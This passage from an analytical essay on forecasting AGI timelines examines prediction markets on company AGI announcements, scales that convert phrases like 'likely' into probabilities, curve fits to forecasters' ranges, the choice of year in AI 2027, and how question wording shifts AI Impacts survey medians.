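The reasoning above treats the two medians as one person's answers. Suppose instead that a panel's three members put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%. In the same order, they put the chance of agreement by 2050, if it comes at all, at 30%, 90% and 50%. The medians are again 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each member's own two answers gives chances for 2050 of 28.5%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 28.5%. If the first and third members swapped their second answers, the median would be 47.5%. Only the institute has each panelist's pair of answers, so only it can do the calculation properly. For everyone else, 40% is a fair approximation.

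The remaining 20% includes both futures without AGI and futures in which AGI exists but the panelists cannot agree that it does. Nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2050, or whether their standards will have risen as AI improved.

### Companies as their own judges

A company's announcement is the easiest event to check. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists prediction markets, has one called *When will any company achieve AGI?*, on whether any company will officially announce that it has achieved AGI. In June 2026, its prices implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029 and a 71% chance before 2030. The claim has to be explicit, so phrases like "AGI-like", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count. A separate Solflare market, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, relies on OpenAI to verify the outcome.

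Remarks by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, soon showed how much the outcome can depend on a question's exact wording. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by Axios, he closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". When someone asked him about AGI, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A personal opinion probably doesn't count as an official announcement that the company has achieved AGI. But under the rules of an earlier market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a claim by any top executive would have counted, and Brockman was given as an example. If that market had covered 2026, it would probably have resolved to "yes" because of his remark.

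Financial incentives also affect what companies announce. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to use the term and Microsoft a reason to resist it. The two companies then agreed that payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Anyone forecasting an announcement in 2025 had to consider the earlier terms. One Manifold trader argued that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that the company only had to claim that it had reached AGI.

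Developers also declare narrower milestones. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had met the goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI chose the goal, made the measurements and declared success itself. Its data showed that agents rarely did high-level planning and that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An outside judge with a stricter definition of an intern could have decided that OpenAI had missed the goal. A forecasting question about the company's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would have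 the same weakness.

Dangerous capabilities can create the opposite incentive. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August 2026 the company would say only that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI must add stronger safeguards to a model with this designation, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to delay it. A question on the designation would resolve to 1 September, although the model may have had the ability weeks earlier.

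The same framework covers AI self-improvement, so a designation in that category would be a datable event for the automation of AI research. According to a TechCrunch report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic warned in November 2026 that it was "very close" to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That warning is too vague to be such an event, though a forecaster can take it as evidence. Under rules like Solflare's, it would count for no more than a claim of "near-AGI".

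### When the event and the capability come apart

An event used as a proxy can fail in two ways. It can happen when the capability is missing, or the capability can arrive while the event does not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives some capability a 40% chance of existing by the end of 2032. If it exists, she thinks there is a 75% chance that the event has happened too, and if it does not, 15%. Her probability for the event is

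0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39, or 39%.

Her 39% for the event is close to her 40% for the capability only because two errors nearly cancel out: a 9% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance that the capability arrives without the event. If she hears that the event has happened, she should be 0.30/0.39, or about 77%, sure that the capability is there.

Metaculus's harder question could be both too strict and too lax. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls its definition too strict because robotics lags behind, and an AI could do remote jobs or help with science without being able to assemble a model car. The review also calls it too lax because the criteria don't test for long projects or original scientific insight. An AI could pass all four items and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Traders in a very small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI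 question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question won't deserve the name AGI. The market's creator will decide by whether he feels comfortable using the word, so this check on the test battery again relies on a named judge.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 led to a dispute of this kind. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. At Astra's launch in September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It got 99.9% with a second harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. OpenAI declared the benchmark saturated, but the foundation uses the lower score to compare models.

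If someone had defined AGI as 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness, both sides of a bet could have claimed to have won on the same day. Naming the harness would have settled the bet but not the argument about AGI. The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejected the label. Tech Trenches adds that Astra's best scores came from closed problems with answer keys, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, is closer to that definition, but OpenAI published no GDPval result at the launch. Even a high score would have left room for doubt, because GDPval grades one-off tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work.

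### Are resolvable milestones easier?

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to define AGI narrowly enough to verify its arrival, and that narrower targets are easier to reach. They infer that this likely makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, but they do not measure the effect.

Forecasters can infer that an event will happen no later than a full capability arrives if any AI with that capability would also bring about the event. An AI that can do every job can pass a school mathematics exam, so an AI should pass the exam no later than one can do every job, provided someone holds the exam. The inference fails when the event's criteria require something the capability does not, such as assembling the model Ferrari when the capability is desk work.

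The XPT provides some evidence for this. Its forecasters also dated "advanced AI", defined by a set of tests that included the adversarial Turing test, the knowledge and coding items and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060, but their probability that Bostrom would be convinced AGI exists reaches 50% only in about 2077, assuming it rises linearly between 2050 and 2100. For all experts, the dates are 2046 and about 2056. Much the same people thus expected AI to pass the tests a decade or more before Bostrom was convinced.

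Who is forecasting seems to matter at least as much as the definition. When the tournament closed in October 2022, Metaculus's medians were 2028 for its easier question and 2040 for its harder one. Hadshar ranks the XPT battery between the two in difficulty. The battery has the video game in place of the robot, though 80,000 Hours treats it as the same as the harder question. If only definitions mattered, the superforecasters' forecast should have fallen between those dates, but it was 2060. At least 20 years of the difference must come from something else, perhaps from Metaculus attracting people who are unusually interested in AI.

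An event can be resolvable even if it is hard to achieve. A company can announce AGI whenever it likes, and traders expect one to do so soon. Growth of 15% in world output is just as easy to verify, but of all the milestones the superforecasters dated, they thought it the least likely to arrive by 2070.

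## Turning phrases and ranges into probabilities

Most people who predict when an AI milestone will arrive give no probabilities. They say that AGI is "possible by 2030", "likely by 2035" or "three to five years away". Comparing such a statement with a forecaster's cumulative probability curve requires working out what it implies about points on the curve. "Likely by 2035" puts F(2035), the probability that AGI arrives by 2035, above 50%. "Possible by 2030" means only that F(2030) is above zero. "Three to five years away" gives two dates but no probability for either.

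### Scales for words

In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He told the story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, which proposed a fixed probability range for each phrase.

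American intelligence agencies now use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has its own scale.

| Phrase | Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% ("virtually certain") |
| Very likely | no entry | 80–95% | 90–100% |
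| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% ("probably not") | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Possible | no number | no entry | no entry |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, since anything "very likely" is also "likely", while the intelligence ranges are separate. An intelligence analyst who calls AGI "likely by 2035" therefore rules out a 90% chance, but a climate scientist using the same words does not. Kent reserved "possible" for events the analyst could not put odds on, and he treated "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms for it.

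Readers who aren't given a scale differ about as much as Kent's colleagues did. In an experiment Barclay and colleagues described in 1977, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned probabilities to such phrases. They agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the others. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found in 1986 that people also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common. So someone who thinks AGI is far-fetched will probably read "likely" as a lower probability than an AI researcher does.

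Readers often misinterpret probability words even when they can consult a published scale. In 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its table. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the intelligence scale on 924 people in 2019. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the official range when readers had no guide, and 66% did when the range appeared in brackets after the word. A link to the full table made little difference. A forecaster who wants readers to understand "likely" should therefore write the number next to it.

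Forecasters of AI rarely do this. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post on how newspapers had misread its forecasts recommended Kent's phrases as a baseline. When someone asked Ord how to explain timelines to ordinary people, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. On the intelligence scale, "probably" means a 55% to 80% chance that it comes before 2040. "Can't rule out" has no number, and it would cover both Ord's own estimate of about 15% before 2030 and Kokotajlo's estimate of nearly 40% for TED-AI.

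### Amodei's "possibly" and "almost certainly"

In February 2025, after the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement by Dario Amodei saying that powerful AI, the "country of geniuses" described earlier, would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

The part in brackets limits the curve's value at 2030. On the intelligence scale, F(2030) is between 95% and 99%, so the 80% interval ends in 2030 or earlier. On Kent's scale, F(2030) could be as low as 87%, so the interval could end slightly after 2030.

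The first part of Amodei's statement tells us very little about his probabilities, because it names two years and none of the scales has a number for "possibly". His wording is consistent with either a 10% or a 60% chance by the end of 2027. If F(2030) is 95% and the probability grows evenly between the dates he names, 10% puts his median in mid-2029 and 60% puts it in mid-2027.

Amodei's claim about 2030 is bolder than his more memorable claim about the early years. Even Kokotajlo gives TED-AI only a 50% chance of arriving by December 2030. If TED-AI and powerful AI are roughly the same milestone, and Amodei's figure is 95%, its arrival by the end of 2030 would favour Amodei over Kokotajlo by 95 to 50, or about two to one, while its absence would favour Kokotajlo by 50 to 5, or ten to one. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that will not prove Amodei's "possibly" wrong.

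Amodei's Paris statement is not enough to estimate his F(2027), but his other remarks from that winter help a little. Ord quotes him as writing in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". This may mean that those two years have more than half the probability, or only that no other pair of years has as much. The same month, he told an interviewer at Davos that he did not know if it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". The Express Tribune article that quotes him, *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), kept the year and "may" in its headline. Together with Anthropic's "we expect" in March, these remarks suggest that Amodei's F(2027) was around a half or somewhat higher.

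A year later, he attached a condition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he made his forecast depend on exponential progress continuing, "which is not certain". If it does continue, he wrote, AI will surpass people at nearly every task within a few years, and it "cannot possibly" take longer. This is a probability of nearly 100%, but only for the case in which progress continues. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he gives that case 80%, and that AI would still have a 30% chance of getting there in a few years if progress slowed. The overall probability is

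0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85%.

On the intelligence scale, that is "very likely" rather than "almost certain". A headline that left out the condition would overstate the forecast by about 14 points. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that in one to two years we "may" have AI more capable than everyone, and "may" is one of the words Kent left without a number.

### Ranges without probabilities

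A range such as "three to five years" also leaves the probability unstated. If the speaker means an 80% interval with equal chances on either side, she thinks there is a 90% chance of arrival within five years. If she means a 50% interval centered the same way, she thinks the chance is 75%. Many listeners will assume that five years is the latest possible date.

Stating the probability of a range helps, but the reader must still decide how to split the remaining probability between earlier and later dates. In a 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years for HLMI in its older, easier sense. Splitting the other 30% equally would give a 15% chance of arrival within ten years. But elsewhere in the study he confidently predicted that there would be no HLMI in ten years. If by this he meant a 5% chance of arrival, he must have put 25% on dates more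 than 120 years away. Asking forecasters for a separate probability at each end point, as in "10% by 2029 and 90% by 2126", avoids this ambiguity.

Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive sometimes say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. He noticed that the median published forecast of human-level AI had moved about a year later for every year that passed. This would happen if people were choosing a comfortable number of years away rather than a date, but it could also happen if they kept learning that the problem was harder than they had thought.

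### Fitting a curve to Ord's range

When a forecast gives only the two end points of a range, people often fit a smooth curve to them to get the probabilities in between. A common choice is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It gives no probability to dates in the past, and it has the long right tail that AI timelines usually have.

Ord's forecast is a good test because he published more than the two ends of his range. In early 2026, he gave an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, a median of 2038 (12 years away), and about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.

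The logarithms of 3 and 100 are 1.10 and 4.61. On a bell curve, the 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the standard deviation on the log scale, or log spread, is

(4.61 − 1.10) / (2 × 1.28) = 1.37.

The centre is halfway between the two logarithms, at 2.85, and a logarithm of 2.85 corresponds to 17.3 years. For the chance of arrival within five years, whose logarithm is 1.61, the distance from the centre is

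(1.61 − 2.85) / 1.37 = −0.91 standard deviations,

and 18% of a bell curve lies below that point.

The 18% is close to Ord's one in five, but the curve's median is in about 2043 rather than 2038. By 2038, the curve reaches only 39%. Fitting it through a different pair of his points moves the error elsewhere.

| Points the curve passes through | Log spread | 10% point | Chance within 5 years | Median | 90% point |
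|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 1.37 | 3 years | 18% | 17 years | 100 years |
| 10% and median | 1.08 | 3 years | 21% | 12 years | 48 years |
| Median and 90% | 1.65 | 1.4 years | 30% | 12 years | 100 years |
| Ord's own figures | | 3 years | about 20% | 12 years | 100 years |

Ord's three points are too lopsided for any lognormal to pass through all of them. In a lognormal, the ratio of the median to the 10% point equals the ratio of the 90% point to the median. Ord's median is four times his 10% point, but his 90% point is more than eight times his median.

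Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC has the same shape. Its 10% point was about 1.5 years away, its median 6.5 years and its 90% point nearly 60 years. A lognormal through the 10% and 90% points would put the median about three years too late. Both forecasters may be combining two scenarios, which would explain why a single-peaked curve fits badly. In one, current methods get there soon. In the other, they stall and nobody knows how long the next approach will take.

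A fitted curve is therefore most reliable near the points the forecaster stated. Five years is close to Ord's 10% point, so the first two fits roughly agree there, but the 3-to-100-year range doesn't determine the median. Joining his three points with straight lines does better than any of the lognormals, giving a 19% chance within five years and the right median. A lognormal also eventually reaches 100%, so it assigns no probability to the milestone never arriving. Researchers who fit gamma curves, another smooth family, to survey answers make the same kind of choice.

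### Coding old predictions

People who study past forecasts must convert dozens of statements this way, usually without being able to ask the speakers what they meant. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 published predictions of human-level AI to a single "median" date. If someone gave a year by which they thought AI was 50% likely, Armstrong used that year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. For phrases like "within thirty years", he judged from context whether the speaker meant a range or an end date.

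The research group AI Impacts later edited the collection down to 65 predictions, removing duplicates and survey results, among other things. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists up to two years for each prediction. One is the earliest year in which AI is more likely than not to exist, according to the statement, and the other is the latest year in which it is less likely than not to exist. A vague or one-sided statement may give only one.

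In 1965, for example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists this as a prediction for 1985. The table applies both sets of rules to Simon's statement and to two simpler ones.

| Statement | Armstrong's single year | AI Impacts: earliest year "more likely than not" | AI Impacts: latest year "less likely than not" |
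|---|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Simon in 1965: within twenty years | 1975 if a range, 1985 if an end date | 1985 | none |
| I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050 | no rule stated | none | 2050 |

Armstrong's method makes all predictions comparable but ignores how wide a range is, so a range of 2030 to 2050 looks the same as a firm prediction of 2040. It can also create differences the speakers didn't intend. AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule could put them 50 years apart.

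Recording a pair of years avoids inventing a midpoint, but the result depends heavily on which date was being discussed. Someone who thinks AI will probably exist by 2020 will say yes when asked whether it will exist in 2060, and their answer will be recorded as 2060. A statement that AI will obviously exist before 3000 is recorded as 3000. The "more likely than not" years are therefore upper limits on people's real medians, and a chart of them makes the speakers look more cautious than they were.

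In the edited collection, the median of Armstrong's dates is 2030. The medians of AI Impacts' "less likely than not" and "more likely than not" years are 2033 and 2037. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* places the median in the 2030s, "depending on how you count". The three medians span seven years, which is small compared with the differences between predictors, many of whom were decades apart, but large enough to matter when checking whether timelines moved by five years between two periods.

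AI Impacts also compared the public statements it analyzed with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the statements did, and the rest gave similar dates. The real gap is probably wider, because surveys often ask directly for the 50% year, while coding public statements tends to make their dates later.

Errors can affect the labels given to forecasters as well as the dates. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a spreadsheet error produced Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agree that it did. One clue was that their public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts.

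Forecasters have trouble converting even their own old statements into medians. For its history of Kokotajlo's medians, the AI Futures Project had only one probability from 2018, a 30% chance of machines matching humans by 2040, which it recorded as a median of "something like 2070". By early 2020 he had moved to 40% by 2040, which the project recorded as a median of 2050, so a ten-point increase in probability moved the median twenty years earlier. Both conversions happen to fit a lognormal with a log spread of about 1.6. With the narrower spread of 1.08 from the second fit to Ord's figures, the 2018 median would have been about 2057. The history also includes a 2020 statement about when the world would pass a "point of no return", which is a different milestone from AGI.

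### The year in *AI 2027*

A scenario has to put its events in particular years, and readers tend to take those years as predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI automating coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of the year. When it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2028, and his coauthor Lifland's was 2031.

The scenario's 2027 date came from an earlier forecast. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 only two months before publication. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The authors also still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely single year. In his 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo had promised a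 sequel about 2027 and beyond, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new scenario as that sequel.

Even a forecaster's most likely year can have a low probability. On the curve Ord examined, Kokotajlo gave 28% to dates before January 2029, and at least 10 percentage points of that went to 2027 or earlier. That left at most 18% for 2028, his most likely year. A story set in the most likely year of such a curve will probably have the wrong date, even if the forecaster's judgement is perfect.

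Lifland raised a related difficulty with choosing the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%, so a scenario with none is less likely than not. Delays are easy to leave out in the same way, and a scenario without them will tend to date events too early.

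In the comments under Ord's essay, one reader thought that choosing the most likely year for the title was slightly dishonest. With medians of 2028 and 2031, he would have expected 2029 or 2030. He also worried that once 2027 had passed, people would say that technologists are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. One of the authors replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it isn't too far out in the tails of the distribution and the authors are open about it. The scenario followed Kokotajlo's view because he led the project, but the author conceded that a date between the team's views would probably have been reasonable. Another commenter defended the early date, arguing that people should hear about a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to come so soon.

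The authors' defence is weakest on how openly they presented their forecast. The scenario included caveats about uncertainty, but *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025) reports that at the launch Kokotajlo said "We predict" that AI agents would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Most listeners would take that to mean a chance well above 50%, although his median was 2028. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The AI Futures Project has also acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians very prominently. Newspapers were wrong to treat 2027 as a firm prediction, but the authors had made it easy to misread the forecast that way.

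Lifland told AXRP that the name made people focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the median. He still thought the effect was good overall, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title, but the year is not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe Plan A as a proposal for what the world should do rather than a prediction.

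## Why survey answers depend on the wording

Survey organisers ask AI researchers directly for years and probabilities, and the answers depend heavily on how they word the question. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) under an older, easier definition that covers only most professions. The median answer was 2040. In 2016, AI Impacts asked about a harder version that covers every task, and the median was 2061. Anyone who saw only the dates could conclude that researchers had become more pessimistic.

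A small poll from October 2026 also used an easier definition and got an early date. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI by 2031 at the latest, while the most recent AI Impacts median for HLMI is 2042. The two groups answered almost two years apart, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

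### From individual answers to a median year

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, each time inviting people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the 2022 and 2023 rounds worked, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the other rounds as very similar.

The organisers randomly assign each participant to answer questions about one of two milestones. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL). In both definitions, the organisers tell respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

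Each participant then gives three points on a curve. Half of them see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each.

The researchers fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve has two parameters, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. For each calendar year, they average the probabilities from everyone's curves. The published median is the year in which that average passes 50%.

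| Survey | Respondents | HLMI median | FAOL median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace first reported that year's HLMI median as 2059.)

AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives these dates and reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers were more than 18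 months old when they were published, so the 2042 median does not reflect the AI models released in 2025 and 2026.

The drop between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be chance. Grace and colleagues found it statistically significant for both milestones among respondents who gave years. The survey's expansion from two venues to six probably doesn't explain the drop either, because in 2023 researchers from the original two held much the same views as the others.

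### Naming years or naming probabilities

Respondents give later dates when they have to put probabilities on fixed years than when they have to name the years themselves. The effect is visible in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, set out before any curve-fitting. These are the median answers:

| Milestone | When respondents name the years | When respondents name the probabilities |
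|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For HLMI, the 50% point is 20 years away in one question format and 40 in the other. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues got 17 and 34 years. If AI Impacts had used only one format, its 2023 median would have been either 2040 or 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the median since the previous survey. Both surveys mixed the two formats in the same way, so the drop is still informative, but the 2047 median depends on the mix.

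The wording had the same effect on forecasts for individual jobs. People who gave probabilities put the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 at 50%, but about 85% of those who gave years thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

One possible reason is that people asked for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving must treat it as almost certain to happen eventually, while people asked for probabilities by fixed dates can answer 0% every time. For FAOL, at least 15% of the second group answered 0% even for the most distant date, 50 years ahead.

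The probability format also leaves a lot for the fitted curve to fill in. Take a respondent who gave the three median answers for FAOL, which were 0%, 2% and 10%. She has said nothing about when her probability will reach 50%, but a gamma curve supplies a date. The version with a shape parameter of 2 fits her answers almost exactly:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/94) × e^(−t/94),

where t is the number of years after 2023. It gives 2% at 20 years, 10% at 50 years and 50% at 158 years, in 2181. A lognormal curve through the same 2% and 10% points doesn't reach 50% until 2252. So the choice of curve moves this respondent's median by about 70 years.

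The choice of curve matters much less once the researchers average everyone's curves. In 2116, when the FAOL average passes 50%, the gamma curve puts this respondent at 26% and the lognormal at 22%, so switching curves would barely move the average. In the real data, some of the fits were very poor, because a gamma curve often can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that matched every point, the overall result hardly changed.

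The raw answers also moved towards earlier dates, so the shift does not come from the curve-fitting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. In 2023, the median answers from people who named years were 40, 70 and 100 years.

### Every task but not every job

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain, because the dates seem to be logically inconsistent. The argument has three steps:

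1. Every occupation is either a set of tasks or one complex task.
2. Once HLMI arrives, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
3. Machines can then do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is FAOL.

FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, so its probability should be at least as high in every year. In the survey averages, it is lower throughout. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The probability of FAOL reached 10% only in 2037 and was still below 20% in 2047.

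Workers have to fit their tasks together over months, and because this is also work they do, "every task" should include it. Respondents may well have left it out and thought of a job as more than its tasks. In another part of the survey, most of them also had to estimate when AI would be able to do some short, self-contained tasks, such as folding laundry, which may have encouraged that reading.

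The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) shrank from 75 years in 2016 to 56 years in the December 2024 survey, but only because both dates are closer. FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 (120 years against 45) and 4.1 times as far away in the December 2024 survey (74 years against 18). If researchers were gradually reconciling the two forecasts, that ratio should have fallen towards one.

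Grace and colleagues do not know why forecasts for FAOL are so much later than those for HLMI. AI Impacts assigns the milestones at random, so the people asked about FAOL are very unlikely to have been more pessimistic in every survey. The choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities is not the cause either, since the gap is large in both formats.

The questions that precede FAOL are a more likely cause. Respondents first estimate when four occupations will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an occupation they think would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give FAOL a date at least as late. The HLMI questions don't prompt respondents to think of the hardest task.

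The raw answers fit this explanation. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073 was 90%, and the median for all occupations was 10%. They expected a few jobs to take a very long time to automate, but did not doubt automation in general.

An older survey also found that the last few tasks make a big difference. In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at AI conferences what share of paid human tasks AI could automate, and published the results in 2019. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of those tasks in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years. By these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. An HLMI respondent who is thinking of nearly every task could easily give a date decades earlier than they would for every task. A direct test would be to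 ask some people about FAOL without the questions about particular jobs.

Another suggestion is that people confuse feasibility with adoption when they read about occupations, and forecast when machines will have taken the jobs. Sarma and colleagues made much the same mistake. But anyone who made it should also have given dates that were too late for individual occupations. The median respondent put the 50% point for retail salespeople no later than 2043, 20 years after the survey. If that date included more than 20 years for adoption, the respondent must have thought that machines could already outperform salespeople in 2023. Confusion about adoption therefore probably explains less than 20 of the 69 years, unless respondents expected other occupations to adopt machines much more slowly. Müller and Bostrom's question was also about professions, but it produced an early date.

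The HLMI question also instructs respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question doesn't, so respondents could allow for wars and other disasters. However, the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Even if a disruption ruled out automation completely, the chance of avoiding one would have to be 2/30, or about 7%, to explain that gap. Few AI researchers can have thought that a disaster on that scale was 93% likely by 2043.

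The blogger thezvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents did not think very hard. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This may be why the wording has so much influence, but careless answers would be as likely to be too early as too late, and the FAOL date has been much later in all four surveys. Carelessness can explain that only if something else, such as the prompt to think of the last job, pushes answers in one direction.

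Grace and colleagues also estimated the date without using either definition. They asked researchers how much of the remaining distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. A typical area of AI will reach human level before the slowest one does, and both HLMI and FAOL require even the slowest area to reach that level, so the comparison doesn't show that the HLMI date is nearer to what researchers really believe.

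### One forecast from two questions

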